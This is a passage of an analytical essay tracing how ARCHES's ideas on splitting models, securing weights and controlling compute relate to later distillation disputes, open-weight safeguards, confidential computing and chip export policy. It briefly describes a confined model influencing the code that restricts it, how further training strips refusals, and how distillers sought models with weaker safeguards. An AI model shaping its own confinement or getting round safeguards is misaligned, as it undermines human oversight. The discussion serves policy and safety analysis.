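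In Direction 25, ARCHES cites a method for splitting a trained system among several parties, which Martic and colleagues published in 2018. This method could give outsiders a say over the system. It could also improve security, because a thief would have to steal every party's share, and limit the power of any one company, because no party could run the whole system alone. One drawback is that any holder could threaten to shut the system down, and Critch and Krueger warned that a malicious party might abuse that privilege. RAND instead based its levels on the assumption that one organisation holds the whole system.

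Critch and Krueger warned that the techniques in Direction 28 could also make AI systems and computers harder to repair. RAND's SL5 would deliberately create a mild form of that problem to prevent theft. It rules out any way to recover lost encryption keys, and it would keep staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

The same defences could help against an AI that resists correction. A model in an enclave that runs only approved code and can send out little data has few ways to copy itself or alter its surroundings. That protection depends on who writes and approves the code. Anthropic expects that AI systems might do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments once they can automate AI research. If AI systems also reviewed the enclave's code, a model could influence the rules that confine it, and people outside would find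 it harder to step in.

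## Copying or altering a model without stealing its weights

Even if a model's weights were perfectly secure, someone could still obtain its abilities or change its behaviour. "Reimplementation security", the title of Direction 28, could refer to four events.

| Event | What the person needs | Does Direction 28 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | A way past the developer's security | Only as a step towards altering or rebuilding the model |
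| Distillation | A customer's access to the model, and another model to train | Yes, if copying a system's behaviour counts as reimplementing it |
| Altering an open-weight model | A download and a little compute | Yes, and it fits best |
| Rebuilding a model independently | Chips, data and a skilled team | Yes, read literally, but most of its measures would not help |

Critch and Krueger want to prevent people from "modifying or otherwise reimplementing" a system where "such modifications" would endanger others. The phrase "such modifications" suggests a changed version of the original system, as does their comparison with Bob, whom an outsider drugs but does not replace. They present their measures as ways to protect "publicly available AI technologies", which also points to open-weight models. However, they call the modifications they want to prevent "unauthorized", which fits open-weight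 models poorly because the licences of these models usually allow people to alter them.

Programmers use "reimplement" to mean writing a new program that does the same job as an old one, so the word ordinarily covers rebuilding a model independently. Secrecy gives little protection against such rebuilding. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Six months later, two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version, using roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They did not need OpenAI's weights, and OpenAI's paper described the method well enough to follow. Control of hardware is the only one of the three measures in Direction 28 that could have stopped them.

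### Distillation

Distillation copies part of what a model can do by treating it as a teacher. In general terms, it works as follows:

1. The developer of the second model, the student, collects questions and tasks in the areas it wants to improve.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It discards the poor answers.
4. It trains the student to give high probability to the words the teacher wrote.
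5. It tests the student and collects more answers where the student is still weak.

Step 4 uses the same loss as ordinary pre-training, except that the teacher produced the "word that actually came next". Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) distinguishes this authorized use, in which the developer may also train the student on the teacher's internal workings, from "adversarial distillation", in which an outsider sees only the outputs and often breaks the teacher's terms of use. Both use the same techniques, which makes adversarial distillation hard to detect.

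#### What the developers allege

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but gave no figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

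The counts in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) are far larger, but they cover periods of different lengths. Dividing each count by the number of days in its period makes them easier to compare.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
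| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The number of exchanges is a rough measure of how much anyone learned from them. Zhipu also used Claude to judge and clean data, and Alibaba used it to help build its own research tools. Moonshot forwarded some customers' requests to its Kimi model to Claude instead, returned Claude's answers without telling them, and kept at least part of the exchanges for training. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 forwarded requests in one ten-day period. It says it attributes the campaigns to specific companies with high confidence, but outsiders cannot check the account data behind that judgment.

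OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

Earlier that month, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the agency that defends American infrastructure against cyberattacks, had made a broader claim in a joint advisory (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and argued that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. They added that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

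Parts of the advisory are careless. It dates DeepSeek's data collection for V3 and R1 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek updated V3 later that year, which might explain the list but not the dates. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence lets anyone build on it. These problems make the advisory a poor guide to how much the earlier Chinese models relied on American ones, but they don't refute the accusation. Anthropic's evidence for the 2026 campaigns is separate and more detailed.

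#### The replies

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies on this pretext. The foreign ministry also rejected the advisory, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

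Tian Feng responded similarly, in the state-owned *Global Times*, to an earlier accusation made against Alibaba in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that he attributed the accusation to anxiety about losing technological dominance. Tian is a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

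DeepSeek had given a more specific answer in a peer-reviewed *Nature* paper in September 2025. It wrote that it had not trained R1 on reasoning written by OpenAI's models, but that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers those models had produced. A developer can therefore distil a rival's model to some degree just by training on web pages.

Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. One of the two complaints in the dispute is that Chinese companies trained on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms of service, and the ministry's point about common practice is a fair reply to that. The other is that they used fake identities and stolen payment cards to get the answers, which isn't common practice among reputable companies. The Chinese government's published replies do not address this second complaint in detail.

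#### What distillation does to safeguards and thresholds

RAND's security levels do not protect against distillation, because the distiller queries the model as any other customer would. The copy can still be dangerous. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a distilled model can help with biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. A developer could train its own safeguards into the distilled model, but they need not match Claude's.

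The student's developer also needs surprisingly little compute for this stage. Suppose each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, which is an invented but plausible figure. That makes about 3 × 10^11 tokens. Training a student the size of DeepSeek-V3 on them once would take:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10 parameters) × (3 × 10^11 tokens) ≈ 7 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 2% of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, and less than a hundredth of the European threshold for systemic risk. The EU counts compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, but here the teacher model generated the data on another company's computers, and the distiller cannot know how much compute that took. A developer could therefore stay below 10^25 FLOP while acquiring abilities that took another company far more compute to create. Distillation may also explain part of DeepSeek's apparent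 efficiency. The advisory argues that the $5.6 million training cost often quoted for V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

Developers have some defences against distillation. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, uses classifiers to detect distillation, and can require users it suspects to prove their identity. Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, found that its safeguards degraded the results, and gave up. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards weaker. Such defences are therefore only as effective as those of the least protected capable model on the market. On the day OpenAI accused Moonshot, Ruberry reported a warning from Anthropic that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos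 in hacking ability. Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos in April, so if the warning is right, the restriction kept that level of ability scarce for about five months.

The three agencies recommended better detection, information sharing between companies, and subtle changes to the answers given to suspected distillers. Honest customers whom the detector misjudged could also get worse answers without being told. Since January 2025, Zhipu has been on the US government's Entity List, which bars American companies from exporting to listed organisations without a licence. By mid-October 2026, the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the list in response to the distillation allegations. The newsletter post *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) also found no comprehensive federal policy on distillation.

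### Open-weight models

Direction 28 would have developers obfuscate a system before public release if an altered version could be dangerous. Leading developers such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI have instead published weights that anyone can download, run and train further.

Governments have mostly encouraged developers to publish model weights. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict them yet. The EU's AI Act exempts freely licensed open models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. Supporters value open weights because researchers can study a model's workings and companies can adapt it to their needs without depending on its maker, and obfuscation would prevent both uses.

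In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger did not object to sharing harmless systems, and most of the open-weight models of 2023 were probably harmless on the scale they had in mind. Their advice matters more as open models improve. A developer has to know whether an altered version would be dangerous before publishing the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

OpenAI tried to find out before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The resulting model fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" threshold in both areas. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open models. This is probably the most direct test anyone has made of the condition in Direction 28.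 However, it shows only what OpenAI's team could do in 2025, and people can keep improving a published model for years.

#### Safeguards that survive further training

A little further training usually removes a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, sometimes by accident. Researchers have tried two ways of making safeguards last.

One defense is tamper-resistant training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues simulated an attacker during training. At each stage they let this attacker try to restore a dangerous ability, measured how far it got, and adjusted the model so that the next attempt would make less progress. They also trained the model to keep its ordinary abilities. The safeguard survived hundreds of steps of further training, while earlier methods failed quickly, though the model lost some of its general knowledge.

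Qi and colleagues then tested this safeguard and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Small changes to the test, even a different random starting point, could make the safeguards fail. A defence trained against particular simulated attackers may not hold against others. Qi and colleagues concluded that such evaluations can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

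The other approach is to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that there is nothing to restore. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which an automatic filter had removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Filtering took less than 1% of the total compute. The filtered models did little better than guessing on a test of this knowledge and matched the unfiltered models on other tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as earlier methods.

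Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on those 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or ten hours on one H100 at 35% utilization, and costs about $18. The difficulty of collecting the right text and knowing which of it is correct therefore protects against a well-equipped attacker more than the price of compute does. That difficulty may be a real obstacle for an amateur, but it's a much smaller one for a state.

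Filtering has other limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because the knowledge overlaps with ordinary programming. And if one developer publishes an equally capable model without filtering, anybody who wants the missing knowledge can use that model instead.

Tamper resistance resembles another idea in ARCHES, that a system's loyalties might be made hard to change. It also has a milder form of the side effect that Critch and Krueger feared, in which a system's protections work so well that people cannot correct it. A model that resists harmful training may also resist useful corrections. For now, the original developer can avoid this by keeping a copy without the tamper resistance.

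### Obfuscation and confidential computing

Under the strongest form of program obfuscation, someone who has the obfuscated program can learn no more from it than they could by feeding it inputs and looking at the outputs. In 2001, Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

Cryptographers turned to a weaker guarantee called indistinguishability obfuscation. It applies to any two programs of the same size that always give the same output, such as one that computes *x* + *x* and one that computes 2*x*. The obfuscator must scramble them so that nobody who receives one scrambled program can tell which original it came from. This implies that the scrambled program hides its workings as well as any other program of that size could. When ARCHES came out in June 2020, nobody knew how to build such an obfuscator on assumptions that most cryptographers trusted.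 Jain, Lin and Sahai published a construction based on such assumptions that August.

The theory advanced a great deal within two months of the report, but cryptographic obfuscation has not become practical for AI. Implementations published by 2025 handled only very small programs, often slowly, while a large language model performs billions of operations for every word. ARCHES called for techniques that would not slow machine learning systems significantly, and cryptographic obfuscation is still far too slow for that. Simpler methods, such as renaming and shuffling parts of a program, are fast but give no such guarantee, and they do little to protect a neural network, because people can retrain it without understanding it.

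Even perfect obfuscation would not prevent distillation, because it could at most limit people to learning from the model's answers, and distillation needs only those answers.

Confidential computing offers a more practical way to hide weights from the person running the model. It relies on hardware instead of mathematics alone, and usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
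2. The chip uses the key to sign a statement of which software it is running.
3. The model's owner checks the statement and, if the software is approved, sends the key that unlocks the encrypted weights.
4. The chip decrypts the weights only in protected memory, out of reach of the computer's owner.

If the approved software only answers questions, the computer's owner can use the model but cannot copy or alter it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how governments should handle very powerful AI, notes that Nvidia's H100 already has such features. Zhu and colleagues at Phala Network, a company that sells confidential computing, found in 2024 that the features slowed typical language-model queries on an H100 by less than about 7%.

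| | Program obfuscation | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| What people have to trust | Mathematical assumptions | The chip maker and the chip's physical defences |
| Where the model can run | Any computer, in theory | Only on suitable chips |
| Cost for a large model | Far out of reach | A small slowdown |
| Stops distillation? | No | No |

Having to trust the chip is a serious weakness. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses inexpensive equipment to extract secrets from protected computers if the attacker has physical access to them. This matters most in the case that concerned ARCHES, where the public has the system and the attacker may own the computer. Confidential computing is much better suited to a developer that rents machines from a cloud company.

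ARCHES touches only briefly on obfuscation that relies partly on secure hardware, citing a 2011 paper by Bitansky and colleagues. But developers who want to keep control of a model have generally found it simpler to host it on servers they control and sell access.

### Control of hardware

The remaining measure in Direction 28 was to control the hardware that people could use to reverse-engineer near-prepotent systems. Three kinds of policy resemble this measure.

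#### Export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would also have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not those of open-weight models. The next administration withdrew the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

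Export limits don't stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay in another country. The Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 to prevent this. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as blocking Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely.

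Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one company's worst-case forecast, but it suggests that controlling hardware can slow a capable rival considerably.

Commentators disagree on how distillation affects this policy. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that it could undercut the controls, since Chinese developers can draw on American models instead of matching American compute. Anthropic argues that distillation makes the controls more necessary, because large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. The arithmetic above only partly supports Anthropic's argument. Training on the collected answers takes little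 compute, but the student must already be a strong model, and building one takes a great deal.

#### Customer checks

ARCHES suggested that cloud companies use machine learning to detect intruders, but policy has concentrated on checking who the customers are. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed the reporting rule for cloud companies that Order 14110 had called for, along with a duty to verify foreign customers' identities. The department had not adopted the proposal when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The November 2026 rule works through chip sales instead.

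AI developers have moved closer to the suggestion in ARCHES. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for suspicious patterns among its own customers and shares what it finds with cloud providers. These checks protect models that a company offers to customers, whereas ARCHES proposed keeping powerful machines from people who would reverse-engineer a system. Neither approach would detect someone working on a downloaded model at home.

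#### Chip location

Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating advanced chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming each chip's recipient, inspectors would compare records with what is in the building, and the chips themselves would report where they are. The last part relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

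If a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a signed reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, could not reply in less than 25 milliseconds. Someone could delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported chips. By that December, Nvidia had reportedly built location software that customers could choose to install. The company opposes compulsory controls that would let somebody disable a chip remotely, because it says hackers could exploit them. Chinese regulators had questioned it that summer about possible tracking features. Location checks would help against smuggling, but they would not detect a customer using a chip from another country while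 the chip stays where its licence allows.

#### What these policies can reach

Export controls restrict chips based on the buyer's location and the chip's speed, whereas ARCHES would have restricted hardware based on what someone could do with it. An American group that wanted to rebuild a dangerous system would face no export control. The amount of compute involved matters even more. The estimates below assume chips like the H100, running at 35% utilization and costing $1.80 an hour.

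| Task | Compute (FLOP) | Cost of renting chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model at the EU's upper threshold | 10^25 | $14 million |
| Training a student the size of DeepSeek-V3 on 151 million exchanges | 7 × 10^22 | $96,000 |
| The further training in the *Deep Ignorance* test | 1.2 × 10^19 | $18 |

The cost of distillation leaves out building the student model and paying for the answers, and altering a larger model would cost more than $18. Even so, the costs of the tasks differ by factors of more than a hundred. Chip controls can slow people who rebuild a model from scratch and may slow distillers who still need a good student model. They can do almost nothing about someone who alters a small open-weight model, because restricting the necessary hardware would require governments to license gaming computers.

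## Whether the later work can be traced to ARCHES

From 2023 onwards, governments and AI companies did several things that Critch and Krueger had described in 2020. If ARCHES influenced any of them, it probably left a trace, and four kinds would count here:

- a citation of ARCHES at the point where a later author uses one of its ideas;
- a person who worked on ARCHES and then helped to write the later rules;
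- borrowed wording, or an odd detail that two people would hardly invent independently;
- testimony about the source of an idea from somebody who wrote the rules.

Citing ARCHES among general reading on AI risk shows only that an author knew of the report.

### What a missing citation is worth

A missing citation means little in a law but much more in a research paper, because researchers are supposed to credit earlier work and legislators have no such duty. Order 14110 refers to statutes, earlier orders and federal standards, and the EU's AI Act refers mostly to other European laws.

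Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of the difference:

odds of influence afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of no citation if there was influence ÷ chance of no citation if there was none)

The lack of a citation to ARCHES is much weaker evidence against its influence on a law than on a research paper. Suppose a reader starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that ARCHES influenced a particular text. If a law influenced by ARCHES would still not cite it 98% of the time, and an uninfluenced law would never cite it, then finding no citation lowers the estimate only to 19.7%. If a research paper influenced by ARCHES would fail to cite it only 30% of the time, against 95% for an unrelated paper, then finding no citation lowers the estimate to about 7%, and a second, independent paper without one would lower it to about 2%. These percentages are invented, but any sensible ones would give a similar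 contrast.

A researcher may also hear an idea in conversation, forget where it started, and use it without a citation. Critch and Krueger write in their preface that most work bearing on human survival also helps with smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it by the smaller problems. Somebody who took the idea of an oversight trigger from ARCHES might therefore have written about public safety and never mentioned extinction, which would make the source harder to recognize.

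### Five works and their sources

Five works did much to shape how governments and companies think about compute and model weights: RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, the papers by Sastry and colleagues and by Heim and Koessler, and two papers from 2023. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) designed a system for checking that nobody is secretly training a large model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models.

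| Work | Does it cite ARCHES? | Earlier work it does cite or name |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | No | Hwang on computing power (2018); studies of arms control |
| Anderljung and colleagues | No | *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) |
| Sastry and colleagues | No | Amodei and Hernandez (2018); Hwang (2018); *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* |
| Heim and Koessler | No | Anderljung and colleagues; Sastry and colleagues; *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* |
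| RAND | Not among the frameworks it names as sources | Security frameworks from NIST, MITRE and Microsoft |

Heim and Koessler's omission of ARCHES is the most telling. They say that few researchers have written about compute thresholds, and they name only four papers as examples of those that suggest them. Two are in the table, and Heim co-wrote the other two, which concern cloud providers. Heim and Koessler had reason to include ARCHES, which proposed in 2020 that processing power should trigger oversight. They may have left it out because Direction 26 does not mention training compute, but more likely they did not have it in mind.

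They certainly knew Krueger's work, since their references include at least four papers that he co-wrote. They cite one of these for the general claim that advanced models pose growing risks to society, and not for thresholds. (Some of the same reference lists also contain a "G. Krueger". This is Gretchen Krueger, a different researcher.)

The four compute papers share several authors, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence. Heim co-wrote two of them, Shavit co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others, and Anderljung and Miles Brundage worked on both that paper and the one by Sastry and colleagues. People who work together tend to read the same things, so the four missing citations count as perhaps two.

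RAND's case is less certain. RAND relied mainly on interviews, and the 18 experts it thanks by name do not include Critch or Krueger. Other experts chose to remain anonymous, so RAND could still have consulted one of the two.

Some AI safety researchers knew of ARCHES soon after it appeared. Within about two months, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, listed it in the bibliography of *On Controllability of AI* (2020), along with a course on AI safety that Critch had taught at Berkeley. Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can control advanced AI at all, belongs to the audience Critch and Krueger mainly wrote for, AI researchers who already had some interest in existential safety. Lawyers and policy researchers, who did most of the later work on thresholds, were not their main readers.

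ARCHES also neglected related work. Direction 26 does not cite Hwang or anyone else who had written about governing AI through hardware, and Direction 28 cites nothing on protecting AI developers from spies.

### Wording and small details

The term "foundation model" is an example of borrowed wording. Researchers at Stanford introduced it in 2021 for models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues quote that definition and credit it. Order 14110 then regulated "dual-use foundation models", whose definition also begins with training on broad data, and California's SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The similar wording makes the Stanford origin of both legal definitions obvious even without a citation.

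The ARCHES terms "prepotent", "capacity oversight" and "reimplementation security" appear in none of the laws or company frameworks compared here. The laws refer to frontier models and systemic risk, and the companies to critical capabilities. A missing term is weaker evidence against a link to ARCHES than a missing citation, since "prepotent" is an awkward word that a drafter might well have replaced.

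Shared small details can be better evidence of borrowing than shared terms. Editors of old manuscripts work out which copy came from which by looking for shared mistakes, because two scribes rarely make the same slip by chance. Four ideas in the later papers resemble ARCHES closely enough to be worth checking for shared details.

| Idea | Critch and Krueger | Later version | Its apparent source |
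|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in other fields | EPA duties for farms above a certain size | Heim and Koessler: EPA studies that begin when a pollutant passes a set concentration | An EPA document from 1996 |
| A safety margin | Groups will stop just short of a published limit | Heim and Koessler: roughly a tenfold buffer, because developers will find better ways to improve trained models | A 2023 paper on such improvements |
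| Public systems that others scale up | Obfuscate the code before release | Anderljung and colleagues: minimum rules for publishing models 10 to 100 times below the threshold | A gap in their own proposed threshold |
| Hidden stocks of hardware | Adapt supply-chain software to find them | Shavit: chip-producing countries account for every chip | Nuclear inspections |

The EPA example is the closest the two papers come to sharing an unusual detail, since few people who write about AI cite American environmental rules. But the papers cite different documents on different subjects. Heim and Koessler also give two European examples, one of them a law that places special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. They seem to have looked for industries in which a simple measurement triggers closer scrutiny, and any such search would probably turn up the EPA.

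The safety margins have a similar effect but different purposes. Critch and Krueger wanted to allow for people who deliberately stay below a limit, while Heim and Koessler wanted to allow for technical progress after a model's main training run. Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold is hard to get around, because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. The speed-limit comparison in ARCHES is an obvious objection to that argument, and it would have made sense for them to cite ARCHES there if they had known of it.

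The third row is the closest match in substance. Anderljung and colleagues worried that a developer could publish a model just below the threshold and that somebody else could then train it past the threshold. Direction 28 also concerns people who scale up a public system. But the worry follows directly from proposing a compute threshold and noticing that others can continue the training. The remedies also differ. Critch and Krueger wanted to hide how the system works, while Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules on whether and how to publish it.

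Shavit explains his reasoning at length, starting from nuclear weapons. The same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb, so since 1970 international inspectors have checked what countries do with them. Shavit wanted something similar for AI chips. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in its memory, the owner would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the two matched. Tracking the supply of chips matters to this plan because an owner could otherwise hide some. Shavit leaves the spread of finished models out of his design, so it would not help with Direction 28. Neither Critch nor Krueger is among the 20 people he thanks for comments.

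### What Critch and Krueger did next

Krueger is the person most likely to have carried ideas from ARCHES into policy. Two months before the report came out, he and 58 co-authors, led by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). The paper is about how AI developers can make claims about their systems that others can check. The authors recommended work on third-party audits, asked at least one laboratory to measure in great detail the computing power used by a single project, and called for better security features in AI chips. They did not propose that a certain amount of compute should trigger a legal duty.

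Many of the people who later worked on compute thresholds had also co-written that report. Seven of its authors, including Brundage, Anderljung and Sara Hooker, went on to co-write *Frontier AI Regulation*. A year later, Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds. Sastry also co-wrote the report, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites. Five of the 20 people whom Shavit thanked had worked on the report too.

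Krueger was therefore in contact with this group, but that is poor evidence that the group took anything from ARCHES. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* came first and already dealt with audits, compute and hardware, so ideas may have passed from it into ARCHES. Krueger was one of 59 authors, and outsiders cannot tell which passages he influenced.

Krueger's clearest statement on all three subjects came later, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). By then at the University of Cambridge, he was one of its 25 authors. He and his co-authors wanted governments to require developers to register key information about their most advanced systems and to monitor how people use supercomputers. For exceptionally capable future models, they wanted security that could withstand hackers working for a state. *Science* published the final version in May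 2024.

The measures proposed in this paper, which include registration, hardware monitoring and strong security, are close to the main proposals in Directions 26 and 28, so it is the best candidate for a route from ARCHES into the policy debate. Its timing weakens the case, because the first version appeared in late October 2023, days before President Biden signed Order 14110, and officials must have settled the order's thresholds before then. Anthropic had already published its first safety framework in September. The paper could still have influenced later decisions, including the EU's final negotiations that December, but by then many other people were proposing the same measures.

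Krueger also had a direct link to a government. In September 2023, the British government announced that he would help its new Frontier AI Taskforce plan its research. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. This is some influence, but on model testing, and none of the compute rules compared earlier is British.

Critch's later work moved away from both directions. His November 2020 article, *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety*, assessed ten fields, including interpretability, fairness and accountability, but neither oversight triggers nor protection against modification was among them. He did argue that researchers should anticipate what governments will one day want to demand of AI developers and build the tools that make those demands reasonable. This is in the spirit of Direction 26, but he did not propose a threshold. In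 2023, he and Stuart Russell, the founder of CHAI, published a classification of large-scale AI risks by who would be responsible for them. It continues ARCHES's interest in many humans and many systems, but it is not about what should trigger oversight.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

ARCHES cannot be the source of either number, because Direction 26 contains no FLOP figure. The paper could at most have suggested using computing power as a trigger. The best documented explanation for the numbers is that people set them near the computing power used to train the largest models of 2023.

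*Frontier AI Regulation* gives 10^26 FLOP as an example of a compute threshold above which a model might have dangerous abilities. The paper judges that no general model had such abilities yet, which implies a threshold above the compute used for any existing model. It estimates that 10^26 FLOP would cost nearly $100 million or more in compute alone. A company able to pay that could also afford to comply with regulations. The paper lists other options, such as covering any model likely to outperform the best one already shown to be safe, and makes no definite recommendation.

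Order 14110 used the same number, 10^26. The paper first came out in July 2023, three months before the order, but its authors revised it in November, just after the order was issued. The revised text alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the officials took the number from the paper, the authors took it from the order, or both took it from discussions in Washington and at the AI companies.

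The European number has a similar explanation. In questions and answers published in December 2023, the Commission said that the 10^25 threshold covered the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. This is the closest thing to an explanation from the rule's drafters, and it refers to existing models rather than an estimate of where danger begins.

Heim and Koessler describe the two choices as different policies, with the EU covering models at the frontier and the United States only models beyond it. In mid-2024, they placed the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 operations. One model available in Europe, Inflection-2, had officially passed 10^25, and outsiders estimated that a few others had too, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26.

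Neither the order nor the Act explains why it set its compute threshold where it did. The lack of explanation matters more for the decision to use compute at all, since someone in each government had to suggest it and may have got the idea from someone else. It matters most for the order's rule on large computing clusters, which is closest to Direction 26 because it applied to anyone who owned enough hardware. If an official who worked on that rule said the idea came from ARCHES, that statement would outweigh the absence of citations.

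### Older ideas about compute and weights

Work on governing AI through computing power predates ARCHES. In March 2018, Tim Hwang published *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that people who studied AI's effects on society had neglected hardware, and examined how chips and their supply chains affect who can build AI and where. Shavit credits him with early work on the subject.

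Two months later, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which estimated the total compute used to train well-known AI systems. The amount used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, or grown roughly elevenfold each year. They did not propose a regulation, but they popularised training compute, the measure that legislators later adopted. Critch and Krueger wrote instead about the processing power available to a group.

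Concern about theft is also older than ARCHES. In June 2019, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published an article encouraging people to work in information security. They argued that organisations developing very powerful AI might become targets for the best-resourced hackers in the world and would need unusually strong protection. Their argument is much closer to RAND's SL5 than Direction 28 is. In 2022, Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim wrote a long article on the same subject, which Sastry and colleagues cite. RAND thanks Heim for help with its report.

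Events probably did more than any article to prompt RAND's work on weight security. The LLaMA weights leaked in March 2023, and Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, included commitments on security. RAND refers to the leak and to such frameworks in its introduction. RAND wanted companies and policymakers to share an understanding of how well a given set of measures protects a model.

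RAND's Sella Nevo gave his own reason for securing model weights in an interview for VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. He called it "eminently plausible" that models would matter greatly to national security within two years, for instance because somebody might misuse them to develop biological weapons. In Direction 28, Critch and Krueger were concerned that people might alter a system until it endangered everybody. The concerns overlap, but a spy stealing an unaltered model is central to RAND's concern and marginal to Critch and Krueger's.

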